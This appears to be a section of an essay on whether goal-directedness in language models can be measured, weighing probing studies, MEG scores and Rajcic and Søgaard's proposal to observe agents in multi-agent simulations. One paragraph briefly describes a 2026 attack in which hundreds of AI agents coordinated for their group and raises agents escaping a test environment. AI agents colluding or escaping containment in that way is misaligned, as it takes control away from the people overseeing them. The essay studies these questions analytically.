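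The probes recovered a map and the beginnings of a plan, neither of which is a goal. A model whose goal was to avoid the goal square would also need to represent that square's location. In this experiment the instructions supplied the goal, and the moves showed that the model mostly followed them. The probes instead helped determine whether a wrong move came from a wrong belief. Arghal and colleagues cite Rajcic and Søgaard on the limits of behavioural evidence, but then turn to probes, which Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt. The experiment also used only grids that the model could see completely. When part of the map was hidden, both this model and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and moved towards known dead ends.

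### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score reflects how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They think this follows from Dennett's own position that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its context. They add that anyone who looks for intentional behaviour will find some.

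They are right that the score depends on the modeller's choices, as it did for the mouse that always turns left. A car's speed also depends on what we measure it against, but people who agree on that will agree on the speed. Similarly, two analysts who choose the same goal, variables and environment will get the same MEG score. That score may well be zero, so looking for a goal doesn't guarantee finding one. Which description predicts better is also a matter of fact, which is why Dennett thought such patterns were real. But the choice between two goals isn't objective when they predict equally well and we have no test to distinguish them.

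Shah's essay distinguishes two things we may mean when we say that a goal is the best way to predict a system. We may mean only that we know too little to do better, or that the goal predicts the system's behaviour in new situations very accurately. Before Darwin, for example, people explained the complexity of living things by a designer's intentions because they had no better account. Once they understood natural selection, they could make more detailed predictions. An analyst who reports only that a goal beats the alternatives leaves it unclear which meaning applies, and so should also report how accurate the predictions are.

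Rajcic and Søgaard also cite El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found that cells in the brains of mice track progress through a task. They infer that an animal can reach a particular goal without representing it. A probe for a stored goal might therefore find nothing. But researchers can also probe for progress. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to estimate how far GPT-OSS-20B was from the goal square, and the best was off by 2.67 steps on average.

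Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching how systems behave in realistic simulations with many agents, instead of measuring their goals. Observers could study how persistent the systems are, how they respond to norms and how they intervene in their surroundings, without attributing intentions to them. Rajcic and Søgaard prefer this to having people read agents' written reasoning, which they consider laborious, subjective and limited to showing the harm that readers imagine.

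The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports the proposal. Tests of single agents would not have shown hundreds of them sharing information and giving up their own chances for the group. But the agents were in a controlled test environment when the attack began, so a simulation is only safe if the agents cannot get out of it. It is also hard to see how an observer could study persistence without referring to goals, because a system that keeps changing its method may be persistent or erratic, depending on what it is trying to achieve. Finally, a simulation only adds more observed situations, and these may leave out the one that matters, as CoinRun's training levels did.

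Rajcic and Søgaard themselves raise a related difficulty, which is that people will use AI systems in new ways, so a simulation that matches today's uses may soon be out of date. They also consider the reply that measures of goal-directedness are useful tools even if their assumptions are false in theory. They are open to this, provided that researchers state the assumptions prominently and apply the measures only where they fit. This position is close to that of MacDermott and colleagues, who warn that their own results may not hold when circumstances change.

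Others still expect to find goals inside the system. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep it stable. Such a test would need to change the stored goal without changing the system's beliefs or abilities, then check whether its behaviour follows the new goal. Arghal and colleagues' swaps changed what the model had computed about the grid but not its instructions to reach the goal square, so they tested its beliefs about where that square was rather than whether it had a goal.
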